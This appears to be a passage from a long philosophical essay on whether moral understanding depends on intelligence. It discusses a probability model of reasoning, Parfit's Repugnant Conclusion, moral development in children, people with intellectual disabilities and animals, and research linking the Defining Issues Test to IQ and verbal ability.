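A simple calculation helps to distinguish mistakes in the steps of an argument from a mistaken starting premise. Suppose that reaching a verdict soundly requires a sound premise, which a person has with probability *q*, and then *n* independent steps of reasoning, each of which she gets right with probability *p*. Her chance of reaching the verdict soundly is *q* × *p*ⁿ. To illustrate with invented numbers, a fair reasoner might get 95% of steps right and an excellent one 99%.

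| Starting premise | Steps | Fair reasoner (*p* = 0.95) | Excellent reasoner (*p* = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly sound (*q* = 1) | 1 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Certainly sound (*q* = 1) | 10 | 0.599 | 0.904 |
| As likely unsound as sound (*q* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.475 | 0.495 |
| As likely unsound as sound (*q* = 0.5) | 10 | 0.299 | 0.452 |

Suppose an excellent reasoner gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time, and a fair reasoner 95%. In a one-step argument, the excellent reasoner is barely ahead. Over ten steps, she succeeds about nine times in ten and he succeeds about six. If the premise is sound, his chance of success falls below one half at fourteen steps, and hers at sixty-nine. So a small difference in ability matters a great deal in a long argument.

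Halving *q* halves everyone's chances, however able they are. Over ten steps, the excellent reasoner with a doubtful premise does worse than the fair reasoner with a sound one. Even someone who never made a mistake in reasoning would do worse if she started from the doubtful premise, because she would succeed only half the time.

Suppose a man has promised to drive his sister to hospital for an operation, but goes fishing instead because the weather is good. Nearly everyone accepts that people should keep their promises unless they have a good reason not to, and it takes about one more step to see that sunshine is not a good reason. The excellent reasoner is only four percentage points more likely to get this right, and wanting to go fishing probably distorts people's judgement by more than that.

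A short argument can still fail if people don't accept its premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports universal agreement that one ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning toddler, even if it ruins a new suit, and then raises the case of a toddler from the wrong tribe. The reasoning is just as short, but some people no longer accept the premise that the child matters.

Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is difficult in both ways. Derek Parfit set out its best-known puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and a version with made-up numbers goes like this:

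1. Ten billion people have excellent lives, at 100 on a scale where anything above zero is worth living.
2. Make them slightly happier, at 101, and add ten billion other people at 50. Nobody is worse off and the new lives are well worth living, so this does not seem to be a change for the worse.
3. Now put all twenty billion people at 80. This is more equal, and both the total and the average go up, so it seems better.
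4. Repeat the last two steps in the same proportions. After twenty-one rounds there are about 21 quadrillion people, whose lives are barely worth living.

If each change made things better or at least no worse, the enormous drab population should be better than the original ten billion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging populations by their average happiness avoids it, but implies that a world where everyone is in agony would be improved by adding people whose agony was slightly milder. Every other way of avoiding the conclusion also has consequences to work through, so ten steps is a low estimate, and a strong reasoner has a real advantage.

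More intelligent thinkers have an advantage mostly in seeing which beliefs conflict. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of conditions, each of which looks hard to deny. We must therefore reject at least one condition on each list, but the proofs don't show which. In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers and economists argued in a joint paper that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which many of their colleagues regard as a reason to reject a theory outright. Both sides are able and can follow each other's arguments, but they disagree about which premises to start from.

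The calculation leaves out several things. Real steps are not independent. The twenty-one rounds of Parfit's argument are copies of one another, so anyone who understands one understands them all, and a biased person is likely to repeat the same sort of mistake. People also catch errors, often by noticing that they have reached a monstrous conclusion and going back. There may be more than one good way to reach a verdict. People can also reach the right verdict by unsound reasoning. Aristotle pointed out that a false syllogism may still lead someone to what he ought to do, and even a coin flip will answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

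The most important assumption is that *q* has nothing to do with *p*. Clever people may be better at noticing that a premise is bad, perhaps because they see that it conflicts with their other beliefs, and in that case intelligence would help them in two ways. Or *q* may be low for everybody, as some philosophers fear, because evolution shaped our sense of what is obvious regardless of moral truth.

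### Could some moral truths lie beyond every human mind?

Locke's *Essay* warns against assuming that whatever we cannot conceive does not exist. He says that a mole's blindness is no argument against an eagle's eyesight, and that human beings are probably among the lowest of all intellectual creatures. In his view, we are ignorant because we lack some ideas, cannot discover how some of our ideas are connected, and fail to examine the ideas we have. Locke was writing about knowledge in general, but each of these causes could keep people from a moral truth.

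In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They would lack the ideas needed to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, but both would still be true. If one of these people suspected that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, he would be right. Other minds might likewise grasp truths that we never could.

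Nagel's examples come from physics and mathematics, but moral ones are easy to imagine. A community of permanent nine-year-olds might be kind and honest yet see nothing wrong with testing a new drug on patients who had gladly agreed without understanding the risks. Its members would not feel that anything was missing. Nagel also thinks our own grasp of ethics is poor. Later in the book, he calls it a conceit to suppose that we already know the basic principles of morality and have trouble only applying them.

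This shows only that there could be moral truths beyond us. Philosophers have worked on population ethics for about fifty years without solving it. We would expect that if the answer were too hard for human beings, but also if there were no answer or if philosophers just needed more time. Locke would have seen a further difference between ethics and natural science. He thought that we might never know the hidden structure of gold, but that we can know ideas such as justice completely because the mind itself puts them together. That is some reason to doubt that justice has a hidden nature, but there could still be truths about justice whose proofs are too long for any human being to follow.

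Roy Sorensen's paper *Unknowable Obligations* (1995) concerns facts that nobody can discover. You face two buttons, one that will save the city of Greensboro and one that will destroy it, and you can't tell which is which. Sorensen holds that you ought to press the one that saves it, so you have an obligation that you cannot know about. Many philosophers would say instead that you ought to do whatever is most reasonable on your evidence, which here means pressing either button. Even if Sorensen is right, you lack only a fact about wiring, as the Vienna doctors lacked only a medical fact.

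Another of Sorensen's views comes closer to implying a hidden moral truth. He thinks that vague words have exact boundaries which no one can find. On this view, if a rich man ought to give away a substantial part of his fortune, there is some sum, exact to the penny, at which he has given enough, and he could not discover it by thinking harder or by learning more about his finances. Few people accept this account of vagueness, and even if it were true, not knowing the exact sum would matter little, since he can always give a little extra.

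Evan Williams is concerned with failures to examine what we already believe. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he argues that we are probably guilty of some enormous wrong without knowing it. Almost every past society was, and its members mostly thought well of themselves. We could also go wrong in many different ways, for example about animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. If we were 95 per cent sure of being right on each of ten independent questions, the chance of being right on all ten would be about 60 per cent. Williams concludes that societies should do more moral research and make it easier for themselves to change course.

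His argument gives strong reason to expect moral errors, but little reason to think that some moral truths are beyond human reach. The people who came to see that slavery was wrong were no more intelligent than those who had defended it. If our own great wrong resembles those of the past, someone of ordinary intelligence may already be objecting to it.

Some philosophers deny that a moral truth could be beyond the understanding of the people it binds, because, as Kant and Reid argued, people must be able to know their duties. Locke believed something similar. In *The Reasonableness of Christianity*, he answers the worry that people who had never heard of Christ would be condemned for not believing in him. Locke says that God asks of each man "according to what a man hath" and does not expect the return on ten talents from someone he gave only one. He also thought that natural law suits human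 nature, and that people can work out their duties with the faculties God gave them. Constructivists can reach much the same conclusion without God, but this depends heavily on how much extra time and memory we allow the people whose reasoning is supposed to settle the principles.

These views limit what human beings can have a duty to do, but they do not show that people can know every moral truth, because some moral truths are not about anyone's duty. For example, one possible population might be better than another even if nobody will ever have to choose between them. And if duties become fewer as ability declines, a principle too difficult for any human being to understand might create duties only for minds that can understand it.

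## How much moral understanding do young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals have?

Kant and Reid argued that anyone we hold responsible must be able to know their basic duties, but their argument left open whether that includes a child of five or a man with an IQ of 65. Psychologists have since asked young children and people with intellectual disabilities moral questions. Babies and animals cannot answer questions, so researchers have to infer what they understand from where they look, what they reach for and whom they help.

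### Would it be all right if the teacher allowed it?

Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading twentieth-century theorists of moral development, thought that young children see morality as a set of rules that adults impose. According to Kohlberg, a child between about two and a half and six takes "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to be punished". Elliot Turiel, one of Kohlberg's students, doubted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test he devised in the 1970s. An experimenter tells a child about a girl who pushes another girl off a swing, and about a boy who wears pyjamas to school. She asks whether each did something wrong, and then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at another school that had no rule against it.

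By age four, and often earlier, most children answer differently in the two cases. They think pushing someone off a swing is wrong whatever the teacher says, but wearing pyjamas is fine if she allows it. Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's collaborators, found much the same in 1981 with 44 preschoolers, the youngest about two and a half. More than 100 studies have used the approach, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, and even three-year-olds condemn hitting that their teachers or parents permit. When asked why, they give reasons such as "because it hurts".

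A child who thought "wrong" just meant "forbidden" would say the pushing was all right once the ban was lifted. The pyjamas serve as a check, because a child who says no to everything, or who dislikes disorder, would condemn them too. The answers suggest that small children already see some acts as wrong because of what they do to the victim.

Young children could learn the difference between moral and conventional rules without clever reasoning. Nucci and Turiel (1976) watched children of three to five in their preschools and recorded 98 breaches of moral or conventional rules. They concluded that a child who hurts another can learn why this is unjust directly from the victim's response. Breaking a convention, such as by wearing pyjamas to school, doesn't hurt a classmate in this way. Children also act on the difference without an experimenter prompting them. *Preschoolers Understand the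 Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* notes that from about three, they protest when someone harms another person or violates that person's rights.

The permission question may not work as well as these results imply. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 American four-year-olds this question about acts the children had already called bad. Even with the teacher's permission, the children said "not okay" to 70 per cent of the moral breaches, such as hitting and hair-pulling, but also to 64 per cent of the conventional ones. Perhaps a child who has just called something bad does not believe a teacher would allow it. The children rated the moral breaches as much worse than the conventional ones, so they did distinguish between the two, though their answers to the permission question barely showed it.

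Other critics object to Turiel's claim that moral wrongs always involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues interviewed orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, who thought it a serious moral wrong for a son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that these people believed the chicken would cost the father's soul its salvation, so they were condemning a harm. Jonathan Haidt then tried stories written so that no one was harmed, such as one about a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it. Many people still condemned the family on moral grounds. People in the Brazilian city of Recife did so more often than people in Philadelphia, and in both cities poorer people did so more often than richer people.

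Nobody in this debate doubts that small children object to hitting, and Shweder's Hindu and American subjects both condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog. The dispute is about how much else people count as moral. A bigger problem for Turiel is that adults often depart from his pattern when asked about whipping, slavery or wife-beating rather than playground offences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it is still an open question whether his test picks out moral judgements in general. It also warns that a judgement can be a moral one without being true. For example, a child who had learned to see a harmless act as monstrous could show the same pattern when judging it.

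Children's explanations develop much more slowly than their verdicts. Barisnikov and Lejeune (2018), in *Social knowledge and social reasoning abilities in a neurotypical population*, showed pictures of everyday scenes to 351 children and 39 young adults in Geneva. In one picture, a boy falls in the mud and a girl laughs at him. Participants said whether the behaviour was right or wrong, and then why. Explanations scored zero if they were irrelevant, two points if they only described the scene, five if they mentioned how the victim would feel, and seven if they gave a general rule, such as not making fun of people in difficulty.

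| Age group | Moral breaches judged correctly | Conventional breaches judged correctly | Score for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 86% | 74% | 28% |
| 6 years | 94% | 96% | 38% |
| 8 years | 96% | 97% | 43% |
| 12 years | 100% | 97% | 60% |
| Adults | 99% | 96% | 81% |

Six-year-olds judge almost as well as adults but explain their judgments less than half as well. The gap is partly due to the scoring. The kitchen porter's answer, that the boy was scared, would probably earn five points out of seven, or 71 per cent, which is more than the average twelve-year-old scores but less than the average adult does. He would lose the other two points for leaving out a principle that he may not have needed.

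### Babies and the puppet on the hill

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that something like moral preference appears before speech. They showed babies a wooden shape with large eyes that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from behind, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. When offered both the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Other babies showed no such preference when the object on the hill had no eyes and did not move by itself.

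Damian Scarf and his colleagues suggested in 2012 that the babies just liked watching the climber bounce at the top of the hill, which they saw only after the helper had pushed it up. In a paper listed under *An Eye on Animacy and Intention*, Hamlin answered that the climber in Scarf's version did not keep its eyes fixed on the top, so babies may not have understood that it was trying to get there.

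Later attempts to repeat the experiment produced much weaker results. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone received detailed advice from Hamlin and tested older infants with animated films. Only 16 of the 32 reached for the helper. A collaboration called ManyBabies then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months in the final analysis. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 49 per cent of those who watched the climber chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

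The hill experiment no longer gives much reason to think that babies prefer helpers, because its result came from 28 babies in one laboratory and the conflicting result came from several hundred. But babies may show the preference in other settings. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed eleven-month-olds a scene over a video call in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. The babies looked longer at the puppet that returned the ball. Woo and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of many experiments, including failed ones, that still found an overall preference for helpers.

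The preference is fragile, however. In two further experiments, the researchers included puppets that acted one way four times and the other way once. The babies showed mixed signs of preferring the more helpful puppet when the one inconsistent act came last, and no signs when it came first. Even a reliable preference would not amount to much moral understanding, because a baby could be drawn to helpers for their usefulness, without any idea that the hinderer ought to have behaved differently. The case for moral understanding is much stronger at three years than at six months.

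### Adults who struggle with the test

According to *Consciousness reduced*, the British psychiatrist Henry Maudsley wrote in 1883 that some people with severe intellectual disabilities were incapable of "any moral development whatsoever". There has been surprisingly little research on people with milder disabilities. In *Developing an understanding of the literature relating to the moral development*, Langdon, Clare and Murphy (2010) found only twenty suitable studies of people with IQs below 70. These people tended to move through the stages of moral reasoning more slowly than others and might not reach the later ones. The difference mostly disappeared when researchers compared groups of similar cognitive ability.

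This does not mean that intelligence makes no difference. Researchers often matched people by mental age, which is the age at which an average child gets the same score on an intelligence test. They might compare a man of twenty-six with a child of six, for example. If the two do equally well, the man's twenty extra years have not raised his score, and his limited cognitive ability is a likely reason. In one of the twenty studies, IQ and age together accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in children's moral reasoning scores. (The link may be weaker higher up the scale, since Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, found no correlation among 129 children with IQs of 82 or more.)

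Many of the studies used stories like Piaget's. In the best known, one boy accidentally breaks fifteen cups and another breaks one while trying to steal jam, and the child has to say who is naughtier. Piaget thought that younger children judge by the damage and older ones by the intention. Several researchers found that adults with intellectual disabilities also judged by the damage. But participants had to remember and compare two stories, and in one study they did no better than chance on some stories, so they may not have followed them. When another team used comic strips in 2005, children with intellectual disabilities judged by motive and recognised that hurting a person is worse than damaging an object, though they still did less well than typical children with the same verbal mental age.

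A person's surroundings can also lower the score. In a 1941 study, young women with intellectual disabilities who lived in institutions judged actions by their consequences more often than those who lived in the community. The difference was correlated with how long they had lived in an institution, not with their mental age. The psychologist who ran the study suspected that living by order and rules had affected how they thought about wrongdoing.

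Some differences remain even with better materials. Barisnikov and Lejeune gave their picture test to 20 people with Down syndrome, aged 10 to 18, and to 20 typical children with the same vocabulary, who were about five and a half on average. The group with Down syndrome recognised 73 per cent of the wrong acts, compared with 86 per cent for the younger children. Only 6 per cent of their explanations mentioned what the act would do to the victim, compared with 25 per cent of the younger children's. Nearly half of the explanations from the group with Down syndrome were irrelevant, and most of the rest were statements like "you don't do that". Since the groups had the same vocabulary, a shortage of words does not easily explain this. Some of the children with Down syndrome may have had trouble reading faces or picking out the important part of a picture. That would limit their moral insight,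 since a person cannot respond to distress he has not noticed, but it is different from noticing and not caring. An earlier study of adults with Down syndrome found no such gap in mentions of the victim, so the children may have been slower to develop.

Langdon, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *The psychometric properties of the Socio-Moral Reflection Measure*, compared 32 men with intellectual disabilities, whose average IQ was 59, with 28 men who averaged 102. One test asked the men to give their own reasons and the other to recognise reasons that matched their thinking. The researchers expected the recognition test to suit the men with disabilities better, but their answers to it changed a good deal within two weeks, while their answers in their own words were fairly stable. Intelligence accounted for many of the differences between the groups. Even after allowing for it, the men with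 disabilities scored lower overall and on questions about the law, mostly at a stage where people justify right conduct by what they will get in return. (Statistical adjustment of this kind is shaky here, because the IQs of the two groups hardly overlapped.)

None of these men had a known criminal record, although they scored at a level that psychologists associate with delinquency in teenagers. Some of them lived in supported homes and may have had few chances to break the law. But *Social-moral awareness and theory of mind in adult offenders* (2017) compared 21 offenders with 21 non-offenders, all with intellectual disabilities and similar IQs, and found no significant difference in moral awareness. Low scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that someone does not care about other people.

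### Responsibility and belonging

In *Responsibility and Disability* (2009), the American philosopher David Shoemaker compares the responsibility of adults with mild intellectual disabilities with that of psychopaths, who may reason well but feel little for others. People who know adults with mild intellectual disabilities well usually treat them as people who can owe an apology and deserve one. Shoemaker thinks this is right, because these adults can feel what it is like for the person they have wronged and so can understand that person's complaint.

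His later book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), distinguishes being answerable for an act from being accountable for it. Answerability depends on being able to weigh the reasons for and against the act, while accountability depends on being able to take other people's feelings and interests seriously. A man in a group home who takes his housemate's radio may be unable to say why he should have asked first, or whether it would have mattered if she never used it. He can still see that she is upset, know that he caused it, and give the radio back. On Shoemaker's account, she can reasonably be angry with him.

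This works less well when the victim is out of sight. If the same man signs a false benefits claim because a friend asks him to, nobody in front of him is upset, and he needs some idea of public money to see why signing is wrong. So we may have to judge his accountability separately for each kind of wrong.

Almost all this research leaves out people with the most severe disabilities, who cannot follow a story or consent to take part. The philosopher Eva Kittay has written about them, drawing partly on her life with her daughter Sesha. Sesha does not speak and needs help with almost everything, but she loves music and is very affectionate with the people close to her. In *Love's Labor* (1999) and later work, Kittay rejects the idea that a person's moral standing depends on the ability to reason. She thinks moral standing comes from relationships of care, in which everyone has been "some mother's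 child".

Kittay mainly asks what we owe to people like Sesha, and a person can have a full claim on others without being able to judge right and wrong. Critics such as the philosopher Jeff McMahan object that a mother's love gives her special duties but does not obviously create duties for strangers. Kittay's work also bears on the evidence, because relatives and carers see small responses that a visitor with a questionnaire would miss. When Sesha strokes someone who is sad, they are in the best position to say whether she means to comfort that person, although they also have the strongest wish to believe that she does.

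### Can animals act for moral reasons?

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals act for moral reasons without ever thinking about those reasons. One of his examples is Grace, an elephant in Kenya who tried to lift a dying elephant from another family back onto her feet. Rowlands says that if Grace was moved by something like compassion, she was responding to the other elephant's suffering as something bad, even though she could not have the thought that suffering is bad. He calls such animals moral subjects rather than moral agents because he does not think we can hold them responsible for what they do.

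Experiments support the claim that some animals respond to the distress of others. In a 1964 study, rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food. One of the chains then began to give a painful shock to another monkey in plain view as well. Ten of the fifteen monkeys came to prefer the other chain, though it brought only half as much food. Two more stopped pulling either chain, one for five days and the other for twelve.

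In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues put rats in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Over twelve days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube, compared with 5 of 40 when it was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, the free rat usually opened both and left some chocolate for the other. The rats may have opened the tube because they wanted company. They kept opening it when the trapped rat was released into a separate space, but by then they had already learned how. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and his colleagues found that rats did not learn to open the tube if the trapped rat was released into a separate space from the start. The wish for company therefore explains at least part of the behaviour.

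Consolation is harder to explain this way. When one chimpanzee has beaten another in a fight, a third often goes over to the loser and embraces or kisses it, as Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen reported in 1979. Later work at Chester Zoo found that the losers then scratched themselves less, a sign that they were calmer. Even prairie voles, small rodents with small brains, groom a partner more after it has had electric shocks that they did not see. They do this for voles they know but not for strangers, and they stop if researchers block the hormone oxytocin in one region of the brain. So comforting others takes very little general intelligence, though it may not extend to outsiders.

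Many philosophers reply that this is kindness but not morality. Charles Darwin thought that social animals have real sympathy for one another, but he wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a moral being must be able to compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has developed a similar view from Kant. She says that an animal can act on purpose but can't step back and ask whether its purpose is a good reason to act. Since it can't reject a motive, it doesn't govern itself, and she thinks morality is a form of self-government.

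Rowlands answers that stepping back from our urges does not give us the control that Korsgaard wants. A man might feel an urge to hit someone, examine it and decide against it. But if the urge simply came over him, perhaps the thoughts he used to examine it did too. He would then need to examine those thoughts as well, and so on without end. This shows that reflection gives us imperfect control, but it can still make a difference. A man who can ask whether his anger is fair will sometimes find that it isn't and stop, which a chimpanzee cannot do.

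The disagreement is partly about the word "moral". Korsgaard's requirement is reasonable for blame, but as a condition of acting for a moral reason it would exclude many people as well as animals. The porter did not examine his motives before he let the trainee out, and even if he is bad at such self-examination, it would be odd to conclude that his kindness had no moral worth. Nomy Arpaly, who credits Huckleberry Finn with acting for the right reasons, distinguishes people from animals on different grounds from Korsgaard. She doubts that a dog's mind can keep track of such things as respect for persons, which even an unsophisticated human being can. The porter knows that the trainee did not agree to the joke and that his colleagues meant to frighten him, whereas a vole presumably knows only that its partner is upset.

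### What takes more ability

Caring about another's distress requires the least intelligence, since toddlers, many people with intellectual disabilities and, in some form, rodents do it. Distinguishing harmful acts from those that merely break a rule requires more, but most typically developing children can do it by four, at least when the harm is obvious, such as pulling someone's hair. Neither ability guarantees good behaviour, and a four-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong may still hit his sister.

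Small children have more trouble when nobody is obviously hurt. Yucel and colleagues told four-year-olds about a child who took more chalk than another child. The four-year-olds rated this about as bad as breaking a dress code, and far less bad than hitting. Their ratings were no different when the two children had done equal work to carry the chalk outside, although the researchers had expected this detail to make the injustice clearer. In earlier research, children judged unfairness more harshly when the experimenter pointed out how it hurt the child who got less. They could apply the familiar idea of harm to an unfamiliar wrong, but they needed an adult to show them where it applied.

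Children also begin to justify their moral judgments late, and their justifications are limited. *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* reports that preschoolers mostly defended punishing a thief by saying "He stole". That is a good reason among people who already agree that stealing is wrong, but it would not help them decide whether a hungry man may take bread, or persuade someone who thinks he may.

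Young children can give the same answers as adults to hard trade-offs without understanding them as well. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* describes a study in which most children aged three to five thought it right to hurt one person to save five, but only if the rescuer did not have to touch the victim. Adults tend to give the same answers, but philosophers still disagree about whether those answers are right. A child can also reach them by counting the people and disliking the thought of pushing someone, without being able to say what should happen if the one person were her brother or the five had caused the danger.

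The porter may be in a similar position. He can be trusted to notice a frightened boy, and he knows that locking the boy in would be wrong even if the manager approved it. If the manager asked him whether to sack one experienced cook or cut everyone's hours, he would probably want to know who would be upset, a sensible place to start. He would find it much harder to work out what else mattered and how to weigh it.

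## Do more intelligent people judge moral questions better?

If the porter's manager must choose between sacking one cook and cutting everyone's hours, we would expect a more intelligent person to advise her better than the porter could. Some writers once thought psychology had proved this. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (Fair and Fasko, 2025) reports that Albert Wiggam announced in 1941 that science had shown that moral character rises with intelligence. He relied partly on tests of lying, cheating and stealing among more than 10,000 pupils aged 8 to 16, in which the brighter pupils were more honest. But a pupil who finds schoolwork easy has less reason to cheat at it, and honesty depends on self-control as well as judgement.

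To find out whether more intelligent people judge moral questions better, psychologists need a way to score the answers. Most have used Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme or a test based on it.

### Heinz and the six stages

Kohlberg began interviewing people about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz has a wife dying of cancer. A chemist sells a drug that might save her, at ten times what it costs him, and Heinz can raise only half the price. The chemist won't lower it or let him pay later. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, and then keeps asking why.

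Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave into six stages and held that people move through them in the same order, though many stop early. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each stage.

| Stage | What matters most | What someone might say about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal it, because he would go to prison. |
| 2 | Getting what one wants | He should steal it if he wants her to live. |
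| 3 | The approval of family and friends | A good husband would steal it. |
| 4 | Law and social order | He shouldn't, because society depends on people obeying the law. |
| 5 | Rights that a fair society would protect | He should, because a fair law would put her life before the chemist's profit. |
| 6 | Principles that anyone could accept, whoever they were | He should, and he ought to do the same for a stranger. |

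Scorers grade only the reason a person gives for a decision. Someone can reach stage 4 by saying that Heinz must obey the law or that he must steal the drug to keep his marriage vows.

Hardly anyone, in any country, gave interviewers reasons at stage 5 or 6. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999), Rest, Narvaez and colleagues call this an especially serious problem, because Kohlberg defined the whole sequence from the point of view of its highest stages. They suspected the interviews were to blame, since people got credit only for what they could put into words. The porter would do badly in such an interview, and so would Sliwa's Julie, who always does the right thing but shrugs when anyone asks her why. Rest and colleagues also noticed that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists.

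James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, devised the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s as an alternative. People read a dilemma such as Heinz's, rate how much each of twelve considerations matters, and rank the four most important. The considerations include whether it is only natural for a loving husband to steal, whether the community's laws will be upheld, and which values should govern how people treat one another. The last is "postconventional", Kohlberg's word for thinking at stages 5 and 6.

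In the original scoring, a person's first choice is worth four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The score is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional items. Someone who ranks such items first and third for a dilemma gets six points out of ten for it. A few items sound impressive but mean nothing, which helps to identify people who choose whatever sounds clever.

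Rest's group developed the Defining Issues Test, which is much quicker than Kohlberg's interviews, and researchers have published more than 400 articles using it. Some have since put its dilemmas to language models. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed measures of how people make life-and-death moral decisions and judged the test to be one of only two sound ones, though too narrow to be a gold standard.

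### Schooling, vocabulary and politics

People with more education score higher on the test. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) reports that level of education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.7. But the samples ranged from young teenagers to people with doctorates, so these figures also reflect differences in age and ability.

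Studies that follow the same sort of student through college give a better idea of what education itself does. A review of a dozen such studies, with 755 students, found that scores rose by 0.8 of a standard deviation between the first year and the last. That puts the average final-year student above nearly four-fifths of first-years. College does not raise intelligence by that much. Courses in which students discuss moral dilemmas also raise scores, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.09 in groups that did not take them. People can therefore learn a good deal of what the test measures, perhaps including familiarity with talk of rights and fair procedures.

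Intelligence matters too for scores on the Defining Issues Test, which is used to study moral reasoning. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) describe two studies in which they gave the test to adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. These teenagers scored higher than their average peers and higher than college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage appeared to come from verbal ability rather than any other trait the researchers examined. The researchers found no support for the idea that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and they advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

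The test's developers replied with a review of more than twenty studies. They reported that scores still predicted the expected outcomes, including education, helpful behaviour and professional decisions, after controlling for verbal ability or general intelligence.

Both sides could be right. Bright teenagers may do well on the test because they are good with words, while other people's scores differ for other reasons as well. But if the test measures something besides verbal ability, it might be something political. Scores correlate with political attitudes at between 0.40 and 0.65, and higher scorers tend to be more liberal. In 1983, the British psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues asked students to retake the test as if they were left-wing radicals, and the right-wing students' scores went up. They could evidently recognise the high-scoring considerations but had given them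 less weight when answering for themselves.

Rest and colleagues answer that the test predicts behaviour and decisions even after allowing for political views. They add that a conservative or a libertarian can think in a postconventional way, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did. They are right that this is possible, but among ordinary people who take the test, a devout conservative may still lose marks for being devout and conservative.

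### Children who all know it is wrong

Beißert and Hasselhorn found no link between IQ and moral development in German children aged six to eight. They used picture stories rather than abstract dilemmas. In the stories, a child refuses to share, steals another child's sweets, hides someone's things or picks on someone. They asked the children whether this was okay, why, and how they would feel if they had done it themselves.

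All 129 children said all four acts were wrong. The correlation between IQ and giving a moral reason, such as that the victim would be hurt, ranged from −0.12 to 0.10 across the four stories. IQ had a correlation of 0.04 with a combined score for moral motivation and −0.03 with one for guilt. About a quarter of the children said they would feel good after hiding someone's things, and IQ did not reliably predict which children said so.

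A study of this size cannot rule out a correlation of up to about 0.2. It also used an intelligence test of shapes and patterns, with no words. Fair and Fasko object that this kind of reasoning is only one part of intelligence, and the test leaves out verbal ability, which Sanders and colleagues thought responsible for high scores. The two studies therefore do not conflict. Verbal ability may help teenagers rank abstract considerations even if skill with patterns does not make seven-year-olds feel sorry. Beißert and Hasselhorn themselves suggest that the older tests measure something closer to philosophising than to everyday morality.

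Research on gifted children leads to a similar conclusion. Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier (2023), in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, found 21 studies of their moral development. Gifted adolescents usually did better than their peers at moral reasoning and judgement, though the gap varied widely. In one study it was 1.07 standard deviations, which would put the average gifted teenager above about 86 per cent of the others. In another, it ranged from half a standard deviation in their favour to a small difference in their peers' favour. Tourreix and colleagues think that gifted children reason better about complex moral situations, but do not conclude that they have a stronger sense of justice or behave better.

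Even the advantage in reasoning is uncertain, because researchers have often chosen the gifted children badly. Fair and Fasko complain that many studies equate giftedness with intelligence, when a school may have picked children for their marks or musical talent. They describe a Spanish study of 44 children in which an unspecified professional had judged who was highly able. The study measured "ethical sensitivity" with a questionnaire about human rights and civil liberties, which includes attitudes to government welfare services. A child could presumably be very sensitive to other people without having a view on welfare services.

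Fair and Fasko conclude that there is still too little research on intelligence and moral development, especially in adults, and that its results are contradictory. They highlight an early study in which older children of average intelligence scored higher than younger children of high intelligence on two of the four parts of a test of moral judgement. This is consistent with Aristotle's view that good moral judgement takes experience.

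Adults have also answered questions about sacrificing one person to save several. In three studies reported in *Bright mind, moral mind*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found that intelligence was unrelated to people's answers. So whichever answer is correct, more intelligent people were no more likely to give it. One influential theory might have led us to expect otherwise. It holds that people who favour the sacrifice reason deliberately, while those who reject it follow an emotional reaction, in which case more intelligent people might favour it more often.

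### More liberal, or less moral?

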